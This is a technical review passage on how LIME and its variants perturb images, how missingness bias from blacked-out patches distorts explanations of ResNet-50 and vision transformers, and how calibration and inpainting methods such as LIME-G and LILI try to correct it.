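How realistic the samples are depends on whether the segments in a clique are shown or hidden. Shi and colleagues write that they make each sample by "activating a subset of superpixels", and in their notation a 1 marks both a segment's membership of the clique and the presence of its original pixels. If this is meant literally, each sample shows one, two or three segments and fills in all the others. A photograph with 66 segments would then lose at least 95% of them, making the samples less like real photographs than the half-masked ones they are meant to replace.

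Removing the clique and keeping everything else would suit the stated aim better, since each sample would be a nearly intact photograph with a single hole. But three segments out of 66 seldom cover a whole object, and if the network still recognised the dog from its other parts, its output would hardly change.

The numbers in the table favour the literal reading. All six MPS-LIME predictions fall short of Inception's output, and by nearly the same proportion, between 1.3% and 1.7%. The default software can produce this pattern. It always adds the untouched photograph to the samples, and, as Chaves, in *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, sets out, it fits the coefficients by ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Suppose that the network gives nearly blank pictures a score close to 0 and the intact photograph a score of $f$. The surrogate then has to climb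 from about 0 to $f$ when all $d$ segments appear. The penalty is smallest if it spreads the climb evenly, with a coefficient of $s/d$ for each segment, where $s$ is its prediction for the intact photograph. It therefore minimises

$$(f - s)^2 + \frac{s^2}{d}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \frac{d}{d+1}\,f$$

With 66 segments, the prediction falls short by 1/67, or 1.5%. Including the default kernel weights of the nearly blank pictures raises that to about 1.6%. The reported range corresponds to roughly 60 to 80 segments, an ordinary number for LIME's segmentation.

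If the cliques were removed instead, the shortfall would depend on how much the output changed when a small patch was removed. It could be close to zero for one photograph and larger for another, or the surrogate could overshoot. There would be no reason to expect the surrogate to miss by almost the same fraction on six photographs with outputs from 0.56 to 0.99.

This is an inference from six numbers, and it assumes the software's default settings. Shi and colleagues describe a Euclidean distance and a Lasso step, which would not give the same shortfall. If the inference is right, it also explains the high R-squared. The surrogate only has to distinguish one intact photograph from a few hundred nearly blank ones, and if all the blank ones scored exactly 0, R-squared would be above 0.99 for any photograph. The ranking of the segments would then depend on small differences in the network's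 outputs for pictures that are almost entirely fill.

### The follow-up with a nonlinear surrogate

Two months later, Shi, Du and Fan (2020), in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, kept the cliques but replaced the linear surrogate with support vector regression, which can fit curved relationships and ignores errors below a set tolerance. They again describe activating the segments in a clique, and their illustration of sample cliques marks the active segments in green, so the paper does not support the opposite reading.

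On six photographs, the new surrogate's predictions for the intact picture came within about 0.001 of Inception's output. A small tolerance in the fit would leave a nearly constant error of that size on any sample it included, so the close match is little evidence about the coefficients. R-squared ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, against 0.32 to 0.63 for LIME. Two of the photographs, the yawl and the castle, appear to be the same as in the first paper. Their R-squared values were 0.980 and 0.896, slightly below the 0.983 and 0.916 that MPS-LIME had reached with a plain linear surrogate. The gain over LIME therefore seems to come mostly from the change of samples, which also makes the scores incomparable with LIME's.

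The nonlinear surrogate is also less simple than LIME's. Its formula has a weight for each sample instead of one for each segment, and Shi and colleagues don't explain how they turn these weights into the segment scores they display.

The paper also tests the idea on text, with more examples. A language-analysis program finds words that depend on one another, and the method keeps or removes those words together. On 1,000 Chinese reviews rated by a sentiment classifier, the new method had a smaller error than LIME on the original text in 95% of cases and a higher R-squared in 98.4%. The objection to comparing R-squared applies to these 1,000 cases as much as to the earlier six. Linking words also has a drawback, because if two words always appear and disappear together, no surrogate can show which of them the classifier used.

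The same concern about related pixels can also be a reason to change the segments themselves. In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), a user outlines an object by hand, and the software divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately. No segment then crosses the edge of the object, but the perturbed samples still have artificial holes.

### Stratified sampling: wider coverage, same holes

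Rashid and colleagues also change which masks LIME draws, but they ignore which segments touch. For each sample, they draw a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and keep each segment with probability $q$, so that the samples spread evenly from nearly blank to nearly intact pictures. They then apply the correction weights described earlier.

They tested this on 150 ImageNet photographs, cutting each into about 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments and doing ten runs of 1,000 samples for each setting. One measure was range coverage, the width of the middle 98% of the outputs divided by the output on the intact photograph. Another was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the segments' coefficients divided by their mean. For some photographs, ordinary LIME scored low on both measures and produced nearly uniform heatmaps. Stratified sampling covered far more of the range and picked out a distinct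 region. Where ordinary LIME already had enough variation, the two methods gave similar explanations.

A larger spread among the coefficients is not necessarily an improvement, because random error also spreads them. The correction weights make this a real possibility. With 200 segments, they reduce the information in the 1,000 samples to that of about 125 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for weighted samples and before the kernel is applied. But in the hyena photograph, the highlighted area stayed in the same place across all four segmentations, and random error alone would not produce that consistency. R-squared was also higher on average, though the two scores again come from different pictures.

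None of this makes the samples more realistic, since the extra pictures include many that are almost blank and the fill is the same.

### MindfulLIME: filtering samples by the classifier's confidence

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025), in *MindfulLIME*, also use a graph of adjoining segments, for chest X-rays. They state that the method hides the chosen segments under their mean colour and keeps the rest. It starts by hiding one segment at a time. If the classifier's probability for the disease stays above a threshold, the method keeps the sample. Otherwise, it discards the sample and removes that segment from the graph. It then extends the remaining hidden regions to adjoining segments, one at a time, and tests each new image in the same way. A "level" is the maximum number of segments in a hidden region.

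The test is meant to screen out off-manifold samples, on the assumption that a classifier is less confident about them. The threshold for each disease is the classifier's average probability on a small set of X-rays that it labelled correctly. The thresholds range from 0.16 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, to 0.79 for pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung.

But confidence also falls when a hole covers the evidence for the disease, and LIME can't identify the important segments without those samples. In the bird picture, with a threshold of 0.5, hiding the bird lowers the score to 0.1, so the method discards that sample, and no remaining sample hides the bird. Hiding the branch or the sky leaves the score at 0.9, so both of those samples are kept. Hiding the two together triggers the jigsaw-puzzle reaction, and the filter correctly rejects that sample. Every remaining output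 is 0.9, so all three coefficients are zero, and the explanation loses the bird's importance as well as the artefact.

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar compared MindfulLIME with LIME on 200 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities, using three segmentation algorithms and ten runs per image. MindfulLIME's explanations were closer to the boxes in every setting. The filter therefore probably did not often discard the diseased segments, perhaps because hiding one small patch seldom lowers the probability enough. Agreement with radiologists is different from fidelity, however, because a classifier may rely on something outside the box, and a faithful explanation would then have to highlight it.

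They also report 100% stability. They define this score as the overlap between explanations and the radiologists' boxes, averaged over ten runs, but 100% on that measure would require a perfect match with every box, so the figure makes sense only as agreement between runs. That agreement follows from the design, since the method makes no random choices.

At its shallowest setting, the method needs fewer samples than LIME but takes longer. With 66 segments on average, two levels used 261 samples and took 21.7 seconds, while LIME used 1,000 samples and took 12.0 seconds. Four levels used 3,275 samples and took 258 seconds. With 158 segments, four levels used 17,836 samples and took 1,763 seconds, nearly half an hour for one X-ray, while LIME took 13.8 seconds with 1,000 samples.

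## Blacked-out patches in two image classifiers: ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

MPS-LIME and MindfulLIME change which segments a sample hides but keep a flat fill. How much harm a flat fill does depends on the classifier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this harm in two networks. They use "missingness bias" to mean the errors a model makes because of the fill, rather than because the content underneath is missing. In the bird example, this bias is the artefact part of the output.

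ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer with 22 million. The researchers trained both on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the training pictures only by random crops and flips, so neither network learned from pictures with blank patches. They tested both on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

### How each network reads a photograph

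A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, and the next layer slides its own filters over that. After many layers, the network averages the final grid and computes a probability for each class. Every position has to hold a number, so removing part of the photograph means replacing its pixel values with others. The filters process black like any other colour, and many of them respond to the sharp edge around a black square.

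A vision transformer first cuts the photograph into squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. In each later layer it updates every token by mixing in information from the others, an operation called attention. If $S$ is the set of tokens present, the mixture for token $i$ is

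$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \in S} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for its relevance to token $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for any number of tokens, so the same network can process 98 tokens or 196. To remove a patch, Jain and colleagues delete its token after the network has recorded each token's position. The other tokens keep their positions, and the researchers don't have to choose a fill for the missing patch. If a segment has an irregular outline, they delete every token it touches, so the transformer loses slightly more of the picture than the segment covers.

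### Predictions on partly hidden photographs

The researchers blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S. They removed patches at random or in order of salience, which measures how strongly the output responds to a patch's pixels. They used a ResNet-50 to set the salience order for both networks.

ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm. With random patches blacked out, it labelled the picture a crossword puzzle. In the two versions where the patches were chosen by salience, it answered "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". ViT-S answered "flatworm" for two of the three blacked-out versions and "sea slug" for the other.

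The same thing happened across the test photographs. With half of each image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S, with half its tokens removed, still spread its predictions about evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the black fill caused the changes. ViT-S kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing.

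Some changes of prediction are reasonable, such as from "flatworm" to "sea slug", so the researchers measured how close in meaning each new prediction was to the old one. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by their relations. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while ViT-S's stayed related. Nearly every sample from the default LIME image software hides about half the segments, well past that point.

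The bias also affects checks simpler than LIME. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a dataset whose images each show several labelled objects, and compared the predictions for the other objects. A ResNet-50's predictions changed more than a transformer's.

In this comparison, the networks differed both in design and in how their patches were removed. Jain and colleagues therefore blacked out patches for ViT-S as well. It was still far less affected than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead improved its results further. Much of the transformer's advantage therefore remains when ordinary LIME uses an ordinary fill such as black.

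The bias also appeared in the other convolutional networks they tried, and with other fills: the mean colour of ImageNet, a random colour for each picture, and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise the blurred objects. They did not try filling each segment with its own mean colour, which is the default in LIME's software.

ResNet-50's accuracy also depends on the shape of the blacked-out patches. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) divided photographs into similar numbers of pieces in different ways and averaged the model's accuracy over all levels of random blacking-out. The average was 0.18 for square patches and 0.40 for irregular segments produced by the Quickshift algorithm. For square patches, the average was higher (0.34) when the most salient ones were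 removed first. Scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the salient patches tend to lie together. Because LIME's software uses Quickshift by default, the results for square patches probably overstate the problem for a typical user, though an average of 0.40 is still poor.

### LIME explanations in eight colours

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with the 196 patches as its parts, 1,000 samples per explanation, and eight fill colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the top-ranked patches using the Jaccard index and averaged over 10,000 photographs. ResNet-50's explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random lists would (an index of about 0.05 for lists of 20 patches).

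If LIME draws new masks for each colour, some of this disagreement is sampling noise, because 1,000 samples are few for estimating 196 coefficients. For example, if a coin flip decides whether each patch is masked and a linear surrogate captures a fifth of the variation in the outputs, the random error in a typical coefficient is about as large as the coefficient itself. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues also found that LIME's top segments depended on the fill when they used six fills and larger samples.

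The eight explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly by construction, because dropping a token involves no colour and the same explanation was therefore compared with itself. This agreement doesn't show that the explanation is right, or that it would stay the same with a new random set of masks.

### The test that removes the top patches

A common way to grade an explanation is to remove the patches it ranks highest and see how soon the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues graded four explanations on each network: the network's own, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from a network of the other design, and a random ranking.

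On ResNet-50, all four explanations changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the network's own explanation did no better than the random one. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation worked best, followed by the one from its twin. The random explanation and the one from ResNet-50 had little effect.

Jain and colleagues conclude that missingness bias makes ResNet-50's explanations "indistinguishable from random explanations". This is true of the explanations' scores, but the test itself uses blacked-out images. If almost any set of black squares can change the model's prediction from flatworm to crossword puzzle, a perfect explanation would score no better than a random one. The test therefore cannot show how good or bad ResNet-50's explanations are. The colour comparison is more direct evidence against them. For ViT-S, LIME and the test remove patches in the same way, which can favour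 an explanation.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) continues this practice with newer networks, grading explanations of vision transformers by setting all 196 patches to zero one after another. Transformers tolerate this better than ResNet-50 does, but the test still measures how the model responds to the zeros themselves as well as to the missing content.

### Dropping patches

Dropping patches avoids two problems with painting them any fixed colour. *LibraGrad* (2024) points out that painting a patch black removes nothing if the patch was already mostly black. A transformer may also use an unimportant patch to store intermediate results, and it can still do so after the patch is painted black.

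Dropping tokens means that LIME is no longer model-agnostic. The user needs a transformer and has to change how it runs, which is impossible with a commercial model that accepts only complete photographs. Half a set of tokens may also be an abnormal input for a network that always had the full set in training. Jain and colleagues checked this by training a second ViT-S with half its tokens dropped at random. The two transformers behaved much the same as patches were removed, which is good evidence that dropping tokens does little harm on ImageNet.

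Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) rely on this finding in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They drop one token at a time from three vision transformers and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They also show masked photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong but the transformers get right, including a panda that ResNet-50 labels a soccer ball and a brambling (a kind of finch) that it labels a crossword puzzle.

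Samples this close to the original can reveal little, as with GLIME's small widths. For the transformer trained on labelled images, removing the highest-ranked patch lowered its confidence by 0.06 on average, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. LIME's samples, with many patches missing at once, can reveal evidence spread over several patches. Their usefulness also depends more on how well the network handles a small set of tokens.

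### Skipping the holes in a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which makes a convolutional network nearly ignore the masked area of an image. The method passes the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filter runs, it discards the values inside the masked area and pads the border with averages of the visible neighbours, so the mask creates no sharp edge. The final average includes only the visible area. With half the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% without retraining.

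They ran LIME on 512 photographs with each kind of removal. They then greyed out the top 20 segments and measured the accuracy that remained, where a lower figure means that the explanation had found segments the network needed. They also scored how well the coefficients matched the outline of the object:

| Removal method in LIME | Accuracy left, Quickshift segments | Accuracy left, square patches | Match with outline, Quickshift segments | Match with outline, square patches |
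|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.138 | 0.020 |
| Grey | 0.348 | 0.609 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Layer masking | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.250 |

The accuracy figures are better evidence of fidelity than the match with the outline, which has the same weakness as the match with the radiologists' boxes. The test used a grey fill, which should have favoured the explanations that LIME made with grey, but layer masking still did best. The figures also show that a removal test can separate good explanations from bad ones on ResNet-50, at least with a grey fill. Layer masking, like dropping tokens, requires access to the model's internals.

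### Retraining on masked images

Jain and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out at random. Far more patches could then be removed before its predictions changed, and in the removal test its own LIME explanation now did better than the other three. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

However, the retrained network is a different model and may rely on parts of the picture that the original does not use, so it is of little help to someone who has to explain a decision the original made. This problem does not arise if a developer trains a network on masked pictures from the start and puts that same network into use.

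Some training recipes already come close to this. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained partly on pictures with grey areas, and it handled grey patches far better than the standard version. The weakness Jain and colleagues measured therefore comes partly from how they trained ResNet-50. But even with this training, when Balasubramanian and Feizi covered an object along its exact outline, the network still seemed to recognize some classes, such as sunglasses, from the shape of the patch. LIME would then underestimate how much the network depended on the hidden object.

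### Newer vision models

The gap between convolutional networks and transformers looks smaller for later designs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) reports accuracy as more patches are removed. When ResNet-50 had fallen to about 1%, the smallest version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was still at 58%, and ViT-S was at 77%. Results for ResNet-50 therefore don't necessarily apply to every convolutional network.

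Models that answer questions about pictures usually contain a vision transformer, and they inherit some of its tolerance for blacked-out patches. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) finds that such models still answer some questions about diagrams correctly with 50% to 70% of the patches set to zero. But LIME uses the model's probabilities, which can be badly off even when the top answer stays the same.

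In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) set parts of ImageNet photographs to zero and found large calibration errors in four networks, including a vision transformer and SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A calibrated model is right, for instance, 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.7.

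Their correction, ReCalX, needs only the model's raw class scores $z_k$, from which the model computes its probabilities. It divides them by a number $T$ that depends on the share $\lambda$ of the picture that is missing:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T(\lambda)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T(\lambda)}}$$

A larger $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Decker and colleagues chose each $T$ using 200 labelled photographs and ten altered copies of each. In the table below, calibration error is the highest value found at any level of removal. Sensitivity is the average change in LIME's explanation after a tiny change to the photograph.

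| Network | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | LIME sensitivity before | LIME sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.013 | 1.349 | 1.190 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 1.174 | 0.952 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.008 | 1.498 | 1.155 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.030 | 1.215 | 0.963 |

The correction removed 85% to 97% of the calibration error but lowered LIME's sensitivity by only 12% to 23%, so most of the instability must have other causes. Before correction, the transformer had the most sensitive explanations of the four models, even though its calibration error was well below ResNet50's. ReCalX divides all the scores by the same number, which never changes their order, so it can lower a network's confidence that a flatworm is a crossword puzzle but cannot correct the label.

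Decker and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much miscalibration can change an explanation, but it is too loose to help here. At 95% confidence, the bound on the mean squared difference is about 4.9 even with perfect calibration. LIME's coefficients under equal weights lie between −1 and 1, so their squared differences cannot exceed 4.

### A linear correction for medical images

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16, on medical images. In one brain scan, blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. They measure missingness bias by how far the overall frequencies of the answers shift:

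$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share once patches are missing. If the split between two classes shifted from 50/50 to 78/22, the bias would be about 0.17.

Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, replaces the list of class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and the list $b$ so that the corrected answer on a masked image matches the model's original answer on the intact one. Unlike ReCalX, it can change which class ranks first. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of removal, which takes a few seconds each. A correction has 20 numbers for a model with four classes but would have about a million for ImageNet's 1,000, and they warn of overfitting when there are many classes.

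On chest X-rays, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with a mean-colour fill. A version of the transformer that ignored the missing patches, as Jain and colleagues had proposed, still had a bias of 0.150. Retraining lowered the bias to 0.027, and MCal lowered it to 0.009. Retraining did best on brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007, and it usually beat MCal when MCal used a single correction for all levels.

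The X-ray result casts doubt on dropping patches as a general fix, but the measure is flawed. If the missing patches contain the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, so a shift towards it isn't necessarily a bias. Some of the 0.150 that remained may be the correct response to missing evidence. MCal has the same problem, since its fitting rewards the answer "tumor" even when the tumour is hidden. If taken too far, this fitting would erase the tumour's importance, as MindfulLIME's filter did with the bird's.

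With MCal, showing the model only the patches LIME ranked highest on brain scans preserved more of its original confidence. This is partly the goal of the fitting, so it is modest evidence that the explanation is more faithful. In selected examples, LIME also gave less weight to patches at the border of the scan, where a tumour is unlikely.

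## Filling hidden segments with generated content: LIME-G and LILI

ReCalX and MCal correct a model's outputs on pictures with holes. Another approach, inpainting, fills the holes before the pictures reach the model. It uses a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, to create content that suits the surroundings. As Chaves notes, this content doesn't have to match the original. If the missing region contained a dog on a lawn, plain grass is a good fill.

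Only one step of LIME changes: an inpainter $G$ now supplies the hidden pixels. For pixel $u$ in segment $j$, the new value is

$$z_u = z'_j\,x_u + (1 - z'_j)\,G(x, z')_u$$

The LIME software uses the mean colour $\bar{x}_j$ in place of $G(x, z')_u$. The mean colour depends only on the pixel's own segment, whereas the inpainter's fill depends on everything still visible, and therefore on the whole mask.

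### LIME-G and the freight car

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) introduced this change as LIME-G. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a freight car with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.003 when LIME greyed out the background and left the car in view, but only to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car. A surrogate fitted to such samples attributes much of the prediction to the background. With inpainting, the drops were smaller, and the probability fell substantially only when the whole car disappeared.

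The freight car is a single chosen photograph, but Agarwal and Nguyen also recorded the classifier's top label for 100,000 perturbed samples from each method, 500 for each of 200 photographs. Three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), made up about 20.5% of the top labels for LIME's grey samples. If the labels were spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, these three would make up 0.3%. The labels for LIME-G's samples were spread almost evenly across the classes, so inpainting seems to remove much of the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues later measured.

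The 200 photographs were chosen so that LIME-G had given more stable explanations than LIME on half of them and less stable ones on the other half. Chaves also suspects that the setup favoured LIME-G, because Agarwal and Nguyen used roughly rectangular segments with a grey fill, which make puzzle labels more likely, as Jain and colleagues' black squares did.

### Removing a bird

To find out how well each fill removes an object, Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds and replaced everything inside the bird's outline. They then counted how often Inception-v3 still named the right class:

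| Content of the bird's outline | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A grey fill leaves a bird-shaped patch, and the classifier may recognize the bird from its shape alone. Inpainting reduced the share of correct answers by a third compared with grey. Noise reduced it further, but noise also makes a picture less realistic. A low share can mean either that the fill removed the bird or that it confused the classifier. The table therefore supports inpainting as a way to remove objects but provides little evidence about realism.

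Blurring removed the least. Even when the researchers blurred 2,000 photographs completely, ResNet-50 still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32.

### How LIME-G scored against LIME

Agarwal and Nguyen compared the explanations on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. They used three tests, the first of them on ImageNet only:

- **Localisation** draws a box around the highlighted area and counts an error if it overlaps too little with a human-drawn box around the object.
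- **Deletion** resembles Jain and colleagues' removal test but blanks out pixels and averages the probability of the original class along the way.
- **The saliency metric** crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted area, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it.

The saliency score is

$$s = \ln\bigl(\max(a,\,0.05)\bigr) - \ln(p)$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the photograph and $p$ is the probability of the original class on the crop. A crop of a quarter of the picture with a probability of 0.9 scores −1.28, and the whole picture with the same probability scores 0.11. The best possible score is about −3.0, because the formula treats any crop smaller than 5% as 5%.

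Lower scores are better on all three tests. For localisation, the baseline is a box around the whole photograph, and for the other two tests it is a random explanation. The saliency scores come from the 2020 conference version of the paper.

| Test | Baseline | LIME | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | about 39% | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 0.2083 | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
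| Deletion, Places365 | 0.2151 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |
| Saliency, ImageNet | 0.3294 | 0.1191 | 0.1159 |
| Saliency, Places365 | 1.1170 | 0.9597 | 0.9568 |

On the saliency metric, LIME-G only matches LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that both methods highlight whole segments and mostly choose the same ones. LIME-G's gain in localisation is 30 photographs out of 2,000, which could be chance, and agreement with a human-drawn box doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. The deletion test gives stronger evidence for LIME-G. It blanks pixels to the same grey as LIME's samples, which should favour LIME, but LIME-G still did better on both collections.

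LIME-G was also more stable than LIME. The researchers explained 1,000 photographs from each collection five times, with new random masks and 500 samples per run, and measured the rank correlation between the heatmaps (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.57 with LIME and 0.67 with LIME-G for 50 segments, and 0.16 and 0.38 for 150 segments.

According to Agarwal and Nguyen, grey samples often score close to zero whichever segments are missing, so the coefficients depend on tiny differences. In their example, a photograph of a kuvasz (a large white dog), the classifier labelled four of five grey samples "paper towel". The inpainted versions mostly kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was missing, and LIME-G highlighted the eye in every run. However, LIME-G was steadier than LIME mostly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while LIME was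 steadier mostly on birds and medium-sized objects.

### Holes that the inpainter cannot handle

Yu, Lin and colleagues introduced LIME-G's inpainter, DeepFill v1, in *Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention* (2018). One network produces a rough version of the missing content, and a second refines it, partly by borrowing texture from similar patches elsewhere in the picture. In training, each picture had one rectangular hole at a random position. In *Free-Form Image Inpainting with Gated Convolution* (2018), Yu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFill v1 handles irregular holes poorly. Agarwal and Nguyen's near-rectangular segments suited it better than the irregular ones that Quickshift produces.

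The generated fill depends on what is hidden as well as on the shape of the hole. When Agarwal and Nguyen left only the bird visible in 50 photographs, DeepFill v1 filled the background with feathers and beaks. LIME hides background segments as readily as object segments, so some of its samples also leave little visible besides the object.

DeepFill v2, which Yu and colleagues designed for irregular holes, has a different weakness. Chaves tried it on a lion photograph segmented with Quickshift, and it rebuilt the hidden parts of the lion instead of removing them. Agarwal and Nguyen report that switching to v2 did not change their overall results much.

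A better choice of colour can solve part of the problem without an inpainter. Chaves collected 12 photographs on which default LIME missed the main object because hidden segments, filled with their mean colour, still looked much like the original. A tarantula, for example, became a dark, spider-shaped patch. Chaves then filled each hidden segment with a typical colour from its neighbours and, judging by eye, got good explanations for 11 of the 12. DeepGIN, another inpainter, succeeded on all 12 but took six minutes per photograph instead of one. The difficult case was a sticking plaster (a "band aid" in ImageNet), which filled a single segment and so left a patch that looked like a plaster in any colour.

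### LILI: a newer inpainter and wider masks

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainter, LaMa, and named the method LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability). LILI otherwise uses LIME's default settings. In their test, LILI ranked the plaster first, while LIME-G and eight plain colour fills did not.

*Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues, 2021) introduced LaMa, a network designed to fill large holes in images. In an ordinary convolutional network, a small filter in the middle of a large hole covers only missing pixels, and information from the hole's edge takes many layers to reach it. LaMa sends part of each layer's data through a Fourier transform, which rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns that extend across the whole picture. The network adjusts the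 waves and converts them back, so every point of the result can depend on every visible pixel. Suvorov and colleagues also trained LaMa on wide masks.

A capable inpainter can restore an object that LIME needs to remove. Segments rarely follow an object's edge exactly, and the strip left outside the mask can be enough for LaMa to reconstruct what was hidden. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, the mask covers three rose hips but leaves traces around their edges, and LaMa paints the rose hips back in. The classifier then receives nearly the original picture, so the hidden segments look unimportant. When a wider mask covers the traces, LaMa paints background instead. In further examples, widening the mask by eight pixels removed the object and sharply lowered the classifier's confidence.

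LILI widens a mask by tracing the outline of each segment and adding a square of pixels around every point on that outline. It does this once per segment, before sampling begins. For each sample, it then merges the widened shapes of the hidden segments.

Widening also repaints strips of neighbouring segments that the mask still marks as present. Suppose a 299-by-299-pixel picture has 66 square segments, half of them hidden. Widening by three pixels then raises the repainted area from 50% of the picture to about 58%, and widening by eight pixels raises it to about 70%. Suvorov and colleagues tested LaMa with masks covering at most half of the image, so many of LILI's samples fall outside that range.

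### Measuring realism with Fréchet Inception Distance

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. An Inception network describes each image by 2,048 numbers, taken from the layer just before it assigns a class. For each set, FID uses the mean of these numbers, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how they vary together:

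$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated images, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same means and covariances score 0, and higher scores mean less realistic images.

Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 perturbed samples from each method, five per photograph:

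| Method | Fill | FID |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | segment's mean colour | 30.5 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 |

LIME-G's samples, filled in by the older inpainter DeepFill, scored as less realistic than plain patches of mean colour. Generated content therefore does not necessarily bring a sample closer to the data distribution. The most likely reason for the poor score is that DeepFill was trained to fill single rectangular holes, which look nothing like Quickshift's masks. Agarwal and Nguyen's own samples might have scored better because their segments were more regular.

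LILI's score is a clear improvement. FID also suits the task, because Lindl and colleagues were explaining an Inception network, and FID measures how normal the samples look to such a network. But it can't distinguish realistically removing an object from restoring it. An inpainter that put back every hidden rose hip would score close to 0, yet its samples would be useless to LIME because the classifier's output would never change.

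### LILI's explanations, stability and cost

Lindl and colleagues judged the explanations by the saliency metric, using 100 random ImageNet photographs and four mask widths. They kept the best score over 20 crops of each photograph, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen fixed the cropping rule beforehand on other photographs. This makes Lindl and colleagues' scores lower across the board, so the two sets are not comparable. LIME had a mean of −1.63, and the other two methods had these means:

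| Widening in pixels | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | −1.77 |
| 3 | −1.70 | −1.82 |
| 5 | −1.65 | −1.73 |
| 8 | −1.74 | −1.69 |

LILI's best mean, −1.82, is lower than LIME's by the equivalent of a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. Scores vary far more than this between photographs, and the middle half of LILI's scores at that width spans 1.07. Lindl and colleagues chose the best of the four widths using the same 100 photographs, which biases the result in LILI's favour, and they report no significance test. However, LILI's mean was better than LIME's at every width. It was worst at eight pixels, the width that removed the objects in the examples.

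These results don't show that more realistic samples produce better explanations. Without widening, LIME-G scored about the same as LIME on the saliency metric, even though its samples had nearly twice LIME's FID.

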